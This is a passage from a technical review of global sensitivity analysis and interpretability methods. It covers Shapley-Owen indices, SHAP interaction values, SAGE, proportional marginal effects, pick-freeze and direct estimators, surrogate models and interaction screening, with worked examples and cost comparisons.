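The surplus depends on U. In the running example, it is 6 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 1 if nothing else is known, and 7 − 4 − 1 + 0 = 2 if W3 is known. To average over U, we treat the pair as a single player, order it and the remaining features at random, and let U be the set of features that come before the pair. Here W3 comes before the pair half of the time, so the average is 1.5 and the Shapley-Owen index is 1.5/7.

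When the features are independent, a part of the decomposition that involves the pair and other features contributes to the surplus only if U contains all of those other features. A three-way part has one other feature, which precedes the pair half of the time. A four-way part has two, which both precede the pair a third of the time. The index therefore gives the pair's own part full weight, three-way parts a weight of one half, four-way parts one third, and so on. Plischke and colleagues show that it lies between the pure interaction index, which gives the larger parts no weight, and the total interaction index, which gives them full weight.

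### SHAP interaction values

SHAP applies Shapley's rule to a single prediction. The value assigned to a set of features is now the average prediction when those features keep their observed values and the others vary. The running example predicts 3 when W1 and W2 are +1 and W3 is −1. The four terms of the function are 2, 1, 1 and −1 at this input. Splitting each term equally among its features gives SHAP values of 2.17 for W1, 1.17 for W2 and −0.33 for W3, which add up to the difference between 3 and the mean prediction of 0.

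A SHAP interaction value does the same for a pair, with the surplus computed from average predictions instead of variances. For W1 and W2 it is

W1·W2 + (1/2)·W1·W2·W3

At the input above, the value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Changing only W3 to +1 would make it 1.5, and changing only W2 would make it −0.5. The sign shows whether the interaction raises or lowers this particular prediction, which a variance share cannot show.

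*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. The model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. By itself the word "but" lowered the rating, yet its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". This fits the word's role of turning a negative statement around.

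When a model contains interactions of more than two features, an entry in these tables that appears to be the effect of one feature alone can change with the values of other features. This happens because analysts usually want the entries for single features and pairs to add up to the prediction. In the running example, the entries for the three pairs each include half of the three-way term, which adds up to half a term too much. The entry for each single feature must then include −1/6 of that term, so the entry for W1 is 2·W1 − W1·W2·W3/6, which depends on W2 and W3.

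### Four answers for one pair

To summarize SHAP interaction values over a whole population, one can take their variance. For W1 and W2 this is 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, because halving a term quarters its variance. There are then four candidates for the strength of the same interaction, which differ only in how much of the three-way variance they include:

| Measure | Weight on the three-way variance | W1, W2 | W1, W3 | W2, W3 |
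|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction index | 0 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of SHAP interaction values | 1/4 | 1.25/7 | 0.25/7 | 0.25/7 |
| Shapley-Owen index | 1/2 | 1.5/7 | 0.5/7 | 0.5/7 |
| Total interaction index | 1 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |

All the interactions together make up 2/7 of the variance, and none of the rows adds up to that. The Shapley-Owen indices add up to 2.5/7, since each of the three pairs is assigned half of the three-way part. This weakens the case for the Shapley-Owen index, because Shapley effects for single features are attractive mainly because they add up to the total. The pure index describes a plot of average predictions, and the total interaction index is the error from removing the interaction. The Shapley-Owen index has no equally direct meaning, though it does detect W3's interactions without counting the three-way part in full for every pair.

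The Shapley approach also takes more computation. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the pure and total versions for a pair each need the value of only four sets of features, while the Shapley versions need all 2^K sets or an approximation.

### Three choices behind each method

Fumagalli and colleagues trace the differences between these methods to three choices: how to treat absent features, what to explain, and how to assign the higher-order terms.

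Absent features can take fixed baseline values, random values from their marginal distribution, or random values from their distribution given the features that are present. The two random methods are the same when features are independent, but a fixed baseline can give a different answer even then. In the running example, W1 and W2 interact if the baseline for W3 is +1 but not if it is −1.

Shapley values can explain one prediction, the variance of all predictions, or the model's accuracy on real outcomes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, which explains accuracy. It measures how much each set of features reduces the model's loss, compared with always predicting the mean, and uses these reductions to compute each feature's Shapley value. If the loss is squared error and the model is the best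 possible one, each reduction equals the variance that the set explains, so SAGE values are Shapley effects multiplied by Var(f). With a worse model, SAGE values can differ from these scaled Shapley effects, and a feature that makes predictions less accurate can get a negative value. Covert and colleagues used SAGE to find corrupted features in models that performed unexpectedly badly.

The last choice is whether to ignore the higher-order terms, share them or count them in full.

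| Method | Absent features | What it explains | Higher-order terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-statistic | Marginal | Variance | Ignored |
| Shapley effect | Conditional | Variance | Shared |
| SHAP interaction values | Marginal or conditional | One prediction | Shared |
| SAGE | Conditional in theory, usually marginal in practice | Loss | Shared |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Loss | Counted in full |

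The framework helps explain why two tools disagree, but it does not determine which tool is right. Fumagalli and colleagues present the choices as questions for the analyst to answer.

### Shapley values when features depend on one another

Shapley effects became popular largely because they remain usable under dependence. On average, learning another feature never increases the remaining variance, so no feature gets a negative credit in any order. The credits in each order add up to the full variance. Shapley effects are therefore never negative and add up to 1, whatever the dependence. In the correlated additive example, W1 + W2, each feature gets 1/2 at any correlation.

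Pair indices lack this protection because a surplus can be negative. With two features, the Shapley-Owen index reduces to the ordinary pure interaction formula, so it also mixes redundancy with interaction and gives −0.5 for the additive example at correlation 0.5.

Plischke and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a wildfire simulator with ten inputs. When the inputs were independent, the Shapley-Owen index of wind speed and dead fuel moisture was about 0.03. Wind dries fuel, so they gave the two inputs a rank correlation of −0.8, and the index fell to about −0.21. Each of these inputs also had a total index below its first-order index. The index rose for other pairs, such as fuel moisture and the surface-to-volume ratio of the fuel particles, where it went from 0.03 to 0.21. The simulator's equations did not change, so these differences came entirely from the distribution of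 the inputs.

The sign also depends on how the method treats absent features. For the additive example at correlation 0.5, drawing absent features from their marginal distribution gives a surplus of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, or +1/3 of the variance, compared with −1/2 for the conditional version. Neither number reflects an interaction. In an additive function, the marginal version is positive when the two contributions tend to duplicate each other and negative when they tend to offset each other. Fumagalli and colleagues report a negative marginal value for latitude and longitude in a model of Californian house prices and interpret it as redundancy, but offsetting effects along the sloping coast could also explain it.

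Even a single Shapley effect cannot show whether a feature's credit comes from interaction or from dependence. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of two known limitations. The other is that a feature the model never uses can still get credit.

### Credit for unused features

A feature that does not appear in the function can still have a positive Shapley effect if it is correlated with one that does, a result specialists call Shapley's joke. In the simplest case, f = W1, and W1 and a second feature W2 are standard normal with correlation ρ. Learning W2 before W1 removes ρ² of the variance and learning it after W1 removes nothing, so its Shapley effect is ρ²/2, or about 40% of the variance when ρ = 0.9.

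A Shapley value computed from variance can be positive for an input the model does not use. Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode but not their race, and the two are closely related. A regulator may want race to have a positive value, because the predictions vary with it. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model could do without needs race to have a value of 0.

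Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, designed an index for the engineer. Imagine that all the features are known and someone forgets them one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the variance that returns when it is forgotten. Averaging over all orders equally gives the Shapley effects again. Proportional marginal effects instead weight each order by

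1 / (product of the variances that have returned after each step)

Orders in which the least necessary features are forgotten first get the most weight. For f = W1, forgetting W2 first leaves no variance unexplained, because W1 is still known. The weight of that order would be infinite, so in the limit only that order counts, and W2 gets 0. Herin and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as no feature is an exact function of the others, unused features get 0 and every other feature gets a positive share. The shares still add up to 1.

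The new rule also changes how features divide credit when the model uses them all. Take f = W1 + 3·W2 + W3, where W2 and W3 have correlation 0.9 and W1 is independent of both:

| Feature | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 6% | 6% |
| W2 | 52% | 85% |
| W3 | 42% | 9% |

The Shapley effects of W2 and W3 are close because each feature can largely substitute for the other. The ratio of their proportional effects is closer to 9 to 1, the ratio of their squared coefficients. Herin and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of effect, since a feature with a large Shapley effect and a proportional effect of 0 must get its Shapley effect from correlation with other features.

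The proportional rule has a drawback even with independent features, because it no longer splits an interaction equally. In the running example, the proportional marginal effects are 63%, 27% and 10%, so W3's share is twice its Shapley effect. These figures can't be obtained by assigning each feature a fixed fraction of each part of the Sobol decomposition, so they are harder to relate to interactions.

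Drawing absent features from their marginal distribution also removes the credit for unused features. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, compares conditional and marginal Shapley values on f = 2·W1 + W3, where an unused feature W2 has correlation 0.8 with W1. In units of variance, the conditional values for W1, W2 and W3 are 2.72, 1.28 and 1, and the marginal values are 4, 0 and 1. Proportional marginal effects are also 4, 0 and 1, but they don't require predictions for implausible inputs.

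### Algorithms and their cost

The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of features that few analysts go through them all. Song and colleagues proposed sampling orders at random and estimating the explained variance at each step by simulation. When features are independent, Goda's algorithm does this with very few runs of the model. It draws two random inputs and a random order, then changes the first input into the second one feature at a time. If the prediction was s at the start and moves from a to b when a feature changes, that feature gets the credit

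((s − b)² − (s − a)²) / 2

Suppose all three features in the running example start at −1 and change to +1 in the order W1, W2, W3. The predictions are then −3, 1, 3 and 5, and the credits are 8, 10 and 14. Credits from a single draw are poor estimates, but their averages over many draws approach 29/6, 11/6 and 2/6. They approach these values because half the average squared change from redrawing a set of features is the numerator of that set's total index, and Shapley's rule gives the same result for total indices as for closed ones.

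Each draw takes K + 1 model runs for K features, so 10,000 draws with ten features take 110,000 runs. The spread of the credits across draws gives a confidence interval without further runs.

Plischke and colleagues compute Shapley values without going through orders of the features. They estimate the explained variance of every set of features once, use inclusion-exclusion to obtain the parts of the decomposition, and then apply Shapley's weights. For ten features this takes about a thousand batches of runs, compared with 36 million for an algorithm that works through every step of every order. On a test function with 15 features, their method finished in about 30 seconds, while an improved version of the older method completed less than 1% of its steps in the same time. The number of sets still doubles with every added feature, and they put the practical limit at about 20 features, for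 models that take almost no time to run. The advantage over Goda's algorithm is that the same runs also give the Shapley-Owen index of every pair and larger set.

*Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) estimates Shapley-Owen indices only for pairs of inputs. It samples random orders of the inputs and stores intermediate results, which roughly halves the work in an example with four inputs. The goal was to find interactions in models of drug manufacturing, where the number of pairs can be very large, so a second algorithm uses each new simulation for the pair whose index is currently the most uncertain. Ruess approximates the model with a polynomial and computes any Shapley-Owen index from its coefficients, without running the model again.

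Dependence between features makes every method harder, because the absent features must be sampled from their conditional distribution. Plischke and colleagues show that the squared differences above are invalid in their sampling scheme when features are dependent, so they use products of predictions instead. An analyst who has only a dataset can approximate the conditional distribution with nearest neighbors, as Bachoc describes in *Shapley effects*, but this works poorly with many features. Monteiro and colleagues address this problem for simulators of rare failures, where existing methods typically handle fewer than ten inputs. They estimate probability densities from a single sample of failures and get error bounds from the same sample, without running the simulator again.

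### Confidence intervals for Shapley values

These algorithms treat f as given. When the analyst has a limited sample, the Shapley values are uncertain, and two papers from 2026 derive confidence intervals for them.

Gnasso's method estimates SAGE values with the conditional treatment of absent features, using the model's own prediction as the outcome. The target is therefore the Shapley effect multiplied by Var(f). The main technical problem is a bias from squaring. Measuring how well a set of features predicts f involves averaging f over B random draws of the absent features and squaring the error, and the noise in that average inflates the squared error by the conditional variance of f divided by B. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves, computes an error from each and multiplies them. Because the noise in the two errors is independent, it averages out of the product.

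With 500 observations and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value in 91% to 96% of simulations. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained the true values only 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not help. Gnasso advises grouping such features or using a bootstrap to estimate the standard error. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when the method assumed the wrong form of dependence between two features. Dependence is the main reason to prefer the conditional version, but it also makes these intervals less reliable.

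Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, study the two most common summaries of SHAP values, the mean absolute value and the mean square. They use the marginal treatment and estimate these summaries for the true average outcome given the features, rather than for a fitted model. Averaging the squared SHAP values of a fitted model gives a biased estimate, and the bias is negligible only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n as the sample size n grows, which is not achievable in practice. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms that cancel the leading part of the bias. For the mean absolute value, they also replace the absolute value, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows. Their theory requires the recombined inputs to be possible, so it doesn't cover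 data where some combinations of feature values never occur.

Mean squared SHAP values differ from Shapley effects. In the running example they are 4.36, 1.36 and 0.11, which add up to 5.83 instead of 7. SHAP divides each interaction equally among its features before the values are squared, so each member of a pair gets a quarter of the interaction's variance instead of half, and each member of a three-way term gets a ninth instead of a third. Mean squared SHAP values therefore understate the importance of features that act mainly through interactions. W3 gets 1.6% of the variance, compared with a Shapley effect of 4.8% and a total index of 14%.

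An older method, by Williamson and Feng, gives intervals for Shapley shares of predictive accuracy. Gnasso associates it with the marginal treatment, but Whitehouse and colleagues say it values a set of features by the best accuracy any model can reach with them. If accuracy means R², the best model predicts the average outcome given those features, and its R² is the share of the outcome's variance that those features explain. On that description, the method already covers the Shapley effects of the true average outcome, even when features are dependent. All three methods give intervals for single features, not for the Shapley-Owen index of a pair.

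## Estimation by querying the model

An analyst who can run a model at any input can estimate the indices by simulation, without training data or access to the model's internals. The methods below assume independent features. If the features are independent only among units with the same covariates, the methods still work as long as the analyst redraws features within each group of such units.

### Pick-freeze

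Pick-freeze estimation compares the predictions for two inputs that share some of their values. To estimate an index for a set of features S:

1. Draw two complete inputs, W and W′, independently from the input distribution.
2. Build a hybrid of the two. For the closed index, keep the values of S from W and take the rest from W′. For the total index, take the values of S from W′ and keep the rest from W.
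3. Run the model on W and on the hybrid.
4. Repeat this N times and put the N pairs of predictions into one of these formulas:

closed index of S = Cov(f(W), f(hybrid)) / Var(f)

total index of S = average of (f(W) − f(hybrid))² / (2·Var(f))

Gao and Zhao credit the first formula to Sobol′ and the second to Jansen. Once S is fixed, the two predictions in the first formula are independent draws with the same mean, E[f | S]. Their product averages to the square of that mean, so their covariance over all values of S is Var(E[f | S]). Jansen's formula is the total index in the squared-difference form from earlier sections.

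Jansen's formula is more accurate than the covariance formula for W3 in the running example, f = 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, where W3 has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1/7. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is 0.23 for the covariance and 0.03 for Jansen's estimate of the total index's numerator. The covariance multiplies whole predictions, which vary mostly because of W1 and W2. Jansen's formula subtracts one prediction from the other, so the terms without W3 cancel. The covariance estimate is also negative in about half of all samples, although a share of variance cannot be negative.

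*Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) notes that the classical covariance estimator performs poorly for small indices and describes a remedy from Owen. Owen's estimator makes four predictions per draw and multiplies two differences between predictions, instead of two predictions. Each difference comes from changing only W3. Both start from the same value of W3 but use unrelated values of the other features. This cuts the standard error for W3 from 0.23 to 0.06.

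The covariance estimate is also biased, though this is a smaller problem. Computing it involves subtracting the square of the estimated mean, and Owen shows that this makes the estimate too low on average by the variance of that mean. With 1,000 draws in the running example, the bias is about 0.007, which matters only for very small indices. Jansen's numerator does not have this bias.

*Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) uses Jansen's formula for total indices and a covariance formula for first-order indices. The sensobol package also pairs Jansen's formula with a covariance-type one by default. In an example with 10,240 runs of an eight-feature test function, Puy and colleagues estimated a first-order index of 0.72 (standard error 0.07) and a total index of 0.80 (standard error 0.04) for the most important feature. For the third feature,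 the standard errors were 0.015 and 0.002, respectively.

Puy and colleagues also compute the indices of a dummy feature, which the model ignores, and disregard any real feature whose indices are no higher. They therefore dismiss the third feature, although the 95% interval for its total index runs from 0.030 to 0.039. This seems too strict. Jansen's formula gives a dummy feature exactly 0 in every sample, so the dummy's positive score must come from a different formula.

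### The direct estimator of an interaction

The total interaction index is the variance of the double difference divided by 4·Var(f), and its direct estimator copies this definition. For each draw, one runs the model at the four combinations of old and new values of W1 and W2, with the other features unchanged. The estimate of the numerator is

(1/(4N)) · Σ [f(W1, W2) − f(W1′, W2) − f(W1, W2′) + f(W1′, W2′)]²

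In the running example, the squared double difference divided by four is 16 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 5.3, so with 1,000 draws the standard error is 5.3/√1000, or about 0.17. Dividing by the variance of 7 gives an index of 0.29 with a standard error of 0.02.

If W1 and W2 do not interact, every double difference is 0, so the estimate is exactly 0 in every sample, even with a single draw. The alternative is to estimate the total indices of W1, W2 and the pair and combine them by inclusion-exclusion, which gives 0 only on average. For example, take the additive function 2·W1 + W2 and a draw that starts at W1 = W2 = +1 and changes both features to −1. The prediction is 3 at the start, −1 after changing W1 alone, 1 after changing W2 alone and −3 after changing both. Jansen's formula then gives 8 for W1, 2 for W2 and 18 for the pair,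 so the interaction estimate is 8 + 2 − 18 = −8. A draw that starts at W1 = +1 and W2 = −1 and changes the sign of both gives +8. In any one study, the estimate is as likely to be negative as positive.

The table gives the standard error of the numerator for 1,000 draws. "Same draws" means that all three total indices come from the same four predictions, and "separate draws" means that each index has its own sample.

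| Method | Predictions per draw | Running example (true value 2) | 2·W1 + W2 (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimator | 4 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Subtraction, same draws | 4 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Subtraction, separate draws | 6 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

To match the direct estimator in the running example, subtraction would need three times as many predictions with the same draws and twelve times as many with separate draws.

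Fruth and colleagues prove that the direct estimator is asymptotically efficient, meaning that in large samples no estimator built from the same random comparisons has a smaller error. It also outperformed several other estimators in their numerical tests. Jana Fruth implemented the estimator in the programming language R and demonstrates it in the documentation, *Liu and Owen Estimation of Total Interaction Indices*, on a standard test function with three features. Only the first and third features interact, with an index of 0.244. The demonstration uses 1,000 draws, which require 7,000 model runs, and the estimates for the other two pairs are 0 apart from rounding.

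An estimate of 0 does not prove that there is no interaction, however, because a small sample can miss one that is strong but rare. In the lending model described earlier, the double difference is 200 points for 1% of pairs of applicants and 0 for the rest. In 100 draws, the chance of missing this interaction completely is 0.99^100, or 37%. Even with 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 31% of the true value.

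The pure interaction index has no such convenient estimator. Analysts get it by subtracting closed indices, and Owen proves that no average of squares can estimate a closed index without bias. Estimates can therefore be negative, as Puy and colleagues found with a model of population growth. After 114,688 runs, their estimate of the pure interaction between the growth rate and the carrying capacity (the largest population the environment can support) was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.010. The pair still appears to interact, because combining the study's other estimates by inclusion-exclusion gives it a total interaction index of about 0.06, nearly all from a three-way interaction with the initial population.

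The covariance formula of Gao and Zhao, described earlier, needs three predictions for a pair, while the direct method needs four. In the running example, the saving is not worthwhile because the standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.29. The formula helps more with larger sets. For a six-way interaction, the direct method takes 64 predictions per draw, but the covariance of two triple differences that start from the same input takes only 15.

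### How many runs each design needs

If one estimated each pair of K features separately, the direct estimator would take four predictions for each of K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Most of these predictions are the same. All pairs can share the starting prediction, and every pair that includes W1 can share the prediction with W1 alone redrawn. Each draw then takes

1 + K + K(K − 1)/2

predictions, or 211 instead of 760 for 20 features. The predictions with one feature redrawn also give the total index of every feature through Jansen's formula, at no extra cost. With 1,000 draws, the full set takes 211,000 runs. At a millisecond per run this takes three and a half minutes, which is acceptable for many trained models. For a simulator that needs a minute per run, it takes 146 days.

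The next table compares this with the standard designs for Sobol indices. The last column assumes 20 features and 1,000 draws.

| Design | Indices estimated | Model runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two replicated Latin hypercubes | First-order | 2N | 2,000 |
| Winding stairs | Total | NK + 1 | 20,001 |
| Radial | Total | N(K + 1) | 21,000 |
| Two samples and one hybrid per feature | First-order and total | N(K + 2) | 22,000 |
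| Separate pairs of runs | Total | 2NK | 40,000 |
| Two samples and two hybrids per feature | First-order and total | 2N(K + 1) | 42,000 |
| Direct estimator, all pairs | Total, and total interaction of every pair | N(1 + K + K(K − 1)/2) | 211,000 |
| Pick-freeze for every set | All closed indices | 2^K·N | about 1 billion |

The last row comes from *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), which notes that the computation needed to estimate all the indices grows exponentially. Even less demanding designs can use up a small budget of model runs. In an example from *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020), 1,000 runs of a model with 99 features leave only ten draws for each first-order index. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes that a pick-freeze design is not always available and studies rank-based estimators, which need only an ordinary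 sample of inputs and outputs.

The design in the table that needs the fewest model runs uses two Latin hypercubes. A Latin hypercube of N inputs divides the range of each feature into N intervals and takes one value from each. The two hypercubes contain the same N values of every feature, in different orders. To estimate the first-order index of W1, one sorts the rows of the second hypercube so that its W1 column matches that of the first. Rows in the same position then share W1 and differ in every other feature, as pick-freeze requires. Sorting by W2 instead gives the index of W2, and so on for the other features, without any new runs.

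This design gives the share of variance due to all interactions combined, which is 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices, but it cannot measure particular interactions. *Adaptive use of replicated Latin Hypercube Designs for computing Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Damblin and Ghione, 2021) uses the design as the first of two stages. The second stage adds runs for the features whose small or moderate indices need a better estimate, and these runs also give those features' total indices.

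### Winding stairs and the cost of reuse

The radial design starts from one input and redraws each feature in turn, returning to that input before each redraw. Winding stairs redraws W1, then redraws W2 while keeping the new value of W1, and continues through the features in a cycle. Each run ends one comparison and starts the next, so N comparisons for each of K features take only NK + 1 runs.

Reusing runs saves computation but can make the estimates less accurate. Hoyt and Owen (2020) studied this in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* for the sum of all the total indices. This sum equals the mean dimension, which is the average number of features in the parts of the Sobol decomposition, weighted by variance. In the radial design, one unusually large prediction at the starting input enters all K of the squared differences, so their errors tend to have the same sign and add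 up.

How the radial design compares with separate pairs depends on the function. If the function is additive, the radial design is exactly as accurate for the same N and takes about half the runs. If the function is a product of K independent standard normal features, the variance of the radial estimate is about 2K/3 times as large, or roughly 13 times for 20 features. Separate pairs are then much better, even though they take almost twice as many runs.

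Hoyt and Owen also compared the designs on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits from 784 pixels, using 100,000 draws. Their version of winding stairs, which restarts from a fresh random input after each pass through the features, had a lower variance than the radial design in every comparison. The radial design always had a higher variance than separate pairs. For the network's outputs before the final conversion to probabilities, the variance was always less than twice as high, so the radial design was still more efficient because it needs fewer runs. For the probabilities, separate pairs were sometimes more efficient.

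The ranking can reverse when an analyst wants to know which of two features matters more. That comparison depends on the difference between their indices, and errors in the same direction cancel when one index is subtracted from the other. Hoyt and Owen therefore consider the radial design's weakness a strength for ranking features.

### Quasi-random points

Random inputs form clusters and leave gaps. A quasi-random sequence puts each new point where the earlier ones left space. In one dimension, the Sobol′ sequence begins 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.375, 0.875. For pick-freeze with K features, one generates points with 2K coordinates, uses the first K for W and the rest for W′, and converts each coordinate into the feature value at that percentile.

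Halving the error takes four times as many runs with random points, but can take little more than twice as many with quasi-random points if the function is smooth. Puy and colleagues call quasi-random points the safest choice when the function's behavior is unknown, but warn that random points may give more accurate indices when high-order interactions are important. Owen likewise notes that quasi-random sampling generally works best on functions dominated by low-order parts.

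Quasi-random points also make the standard error harder to estimate, because the usual formula assumes independent draws. One solution is to randomize the whole sequence several times and compare the resulting estimates.

### Surrogate models

When each run is slow, analysts often fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, emulator or metamodel, to a few hundred runs and query that instead. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2023) describes simulation from the model itself as relatively robust but requiring many runs to estimate each index accurately.

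Polynomial chaos is a regression on polynomials. It takes polynomials that are uncorrelated under the input distribution, scales each to have variance 1, and fits their coefficients to the model runs. Each squared coefficient is then the variance contributed by its term, and adding up the relevant ones gives any Sobol index without more runs. The running example already has this form, so the total interaction index of W1 and W2 can be computed from its last two coefficients.

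The number of coefficients limits the method. With 20 features, a polynomial of degree two has up to 231 coefficients, and one of degree three has up to 1,771. An analyst with 500 runs might stop at degree two. In the running example, the surrogate would then be 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2. It explains 86% of the variance, but it has no three-way interaction, it does not use W3, and its interaction of W1 and W2 is 1/6 instead of 2/7.

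A Gaussian process surrogate fits a smooth function through the known runs and gives an uncertainty for its prediction at every other input. The user supplies a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs resemble each other. If the kernel is a sum with one term per feature, the surrogate is additive and has no interactions, even if the model does. If the kernel is a product over the features, the surrogate can represent any interaction, but it will usually contain small false ones even when the model is additive, because its predictions between the known runs are not exactly additive.

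How far can surrogate error distort an interaction? The terms of the surrogate that contain both W1 and W2 are the sum of the same terms in the model and in the error. The standard deviation of a sum differs from that of one term by at most the standard deviation of the other. If the average squared error of the surrogate is a share e of Var(f), then

√(surrogate's interaction) lies within √e of √(true interaction)

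with both interactions also measured as shares of Var(f). The table applies this to three true values.

| True total interaction | Possible values when e = 5% | Possible values when e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5% | 0 to 1% |
| 5% | 0 to 20% | 2% to 10% |
| 29% | 10% to 57% | 19% to 40% |

These are worst cases, in which all of the error falls on one pair of features. Still, many analysts would accept a surrogate that explains 95% of the variance, and it could omit an interaction that accounts for 5% of the variance or create a false one of the same size.

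The standard error does not account for differences between the surrogate and the original model. A million runs of a surrogate take almost no computing time and shrink the standard error nearly to zero, but the resulting confidence interval is for the surrogate's index and may not contain the model's true index. A more useful check is to run the original model at the four combinations for a few dozen draws and compare the double differences with the surrogate's.

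The placement of the runs also matters. Designs that change one feature at a time let the analyst apply Jansen's formula before fitting any model, but they tend to leave parts of the input space empty, where the surrogate's predictions are less reliable. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (Yu and Joseph, 2026) arranges such comparisons to cover the space as evenly as possible. The same runs are used to estimate the total indices and to fit a Gaussian process. The estimates help set the kernel, which omits any feature whose estimate is 0. A variant of the design places some of the points freely, which makes feature screening less accurate but allows more flexibility in covering the space.

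### Screening out interactions

The other way to save runs is to skip interactions that cannot matter. With 20 features there are 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and 4,845 sets of four. Most models probably use only a few of them.

In *Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening*, Roustant, Fruth and colleagues (2014) screen pairs of features with mixed second derivatives, which measure how fast the effect of one feature changes with another. If this derivative is small everywhere, the interaction must be small too. For features uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the numerator of the total interaction index is at most the average squared mixed derivative divided by π⁴, and a pair for which this bound is negligible needs no further model runs. For W1·W2, the derivative is always 1, so the bound is 0.0103, compared with a true value of 0.0069.

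*Meta-ANOVA* extends screening to larger sets. Its importance score for a set S shows whether S takes part in any larger interaction. To compute the score, one takes the mixed derivative of f with respect to every feature in S, measures how much it varies with the features outside S, and averages the result over the values of S. The derivative removes every part of the Sobol decomposition that does not contain all of S. The part that belongs to S alone remains but does not vary with the other features, so it adds nothing to the score. The score is therefore 0 if and only if no larger set that contains S has an interaction.

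For features with two values, differences replace the derivatives. In the running example, the effect of W1 is 2 + W2 + W2·W3 per unit, which varies with W2 and W3, so W1 has a positive score. The joint effect of W1 and W2 is 1 + W3, which varies with W3, so the pair also has a positive score and the method keeps the three-way interaction. Without the last term of f, the joint effect would always be 1 and the pair's score would be 0. A score of 0 rules out every larger interaction that includes both W1 and W2, but not the interaction between the two themselves.

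The procedure works upward from single features:

1. Drop every feature whose total index is below a threshold.
2. Compute the score of each remaining feature, and consider a pair only if both members score above a threshold.
3. Compute the score of each of these pairs, and consider a set of three only if all three of its pairs score above the threshold. Continue in the same way up to a chosen size.
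4. Fit a sum of low-order functions to the black box's predictions, using only the sets that remain.

If only five of 20 features interact with anything and the scores are accurate, step 2 leaves 10 pairs to consider instead of 190, and step 3 leaves at most 10 sets of three instead of 1,140. The shortcut resembles the Apriori algorithm, which finds products that shoppers often buy together. Apriori considers a group of products only if shoppers often buy every smaller group within it.

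The weak point of *Meta-ANOVA* is its derivative estimates. It changes a feature slightly and divides the change in the prediction by the step size, which magnifies any error in the black box. The magnification grows with each added feature. If the squared error of the black box is about 0.0001, the guaranteed bound on the squared error of the derivative is on the order of 0.01 for one feature, 0.1 for two and 0.3 for three. These bounds are for recovering the true relationship behind the data, and the actual errors may be smaller. The step size also matters because a model made of decision trees is flat between its thresholds, so very small steps would mostly leave the prediction unchanged.

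A positive score also means only that some larger set has an interaction, not that all of them do, so the sets that survive can include many without one. *Meta-ANOVA* has an optional later step to remove these. Wrongly eliminating a pair is harder to correct, because a threshold that removes the pair also removes every larger set that contains it.

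## Estimation and testing from a fixed dataset

Pick-freeze and the direct estimator need predictions at inputs that the analyst chooses. Social scientists and geneticists usually have only a table with one row per person, which lists the features W1 to WK and a recorded outcome Y. The double difference compares outcomes at four combinations of feature values, but each person supplies only one of them. The November 2026 revision of Zhang and Gao shows how to estimate the interaction from such a table by learning the average outcome for each combination of feature values.

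### Four mean squares and the plug-in bias

Write M(S) for the average square of E[Y | S], the expected outcome given the features in S. The version of the index made of conditional expectations then becomes

total interaction index of W1 and W2 = (M(all features) − M(-W1) − M(-W2) + M(-{W1, W2})) / Var(Y)

As before, this assumes independent features and a shared additive error. If there are covariates X, each of the four sets also includes them. Suppose Y is the running example, 2·W1 + W2 + W1·W2 + W1·W2·W3, plus an error with variance 3. The four mean squares are 7, 1, 4 and 0, and Var(Y) is 10, so the index is (7 − 1 − 4 + 0)/10 = 2/10.

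The obvious estimate, called the plug-in estimate, comes from fitting a regression of Y on all the features, averaging its predictions over the features to be left out, and putting the results into the formula. It is biased because learning algorithms make systematic errors. For example, many pull predictions toward the mean to avoid fitting noise. If every fitted average in the example is 10% too close to zero, each mean square is 19% too small, and the numerator is 1.62 instead of 2.

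More data reduces this bias, but often more slowly than it reduces the standard error, because the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n rows and the error of a flexible regression usually shrinks at a slower rate. In a large sample the bias can then exceed the standard error, and a confidence interval around the plug-in estimate will rarely contain the true value. The Welchowski-Edelmann test avoids this problem by testing for interactions in the fitted model instead of the real ones.

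### Influence functions and the one-step correction

An influence function gives the first-order effect of each observation on an estimate. For the average of Y it is Y − E[Y], since a row with an outcome 10 above the mean raises the average by about 10/n. For the mean square M(S) it is

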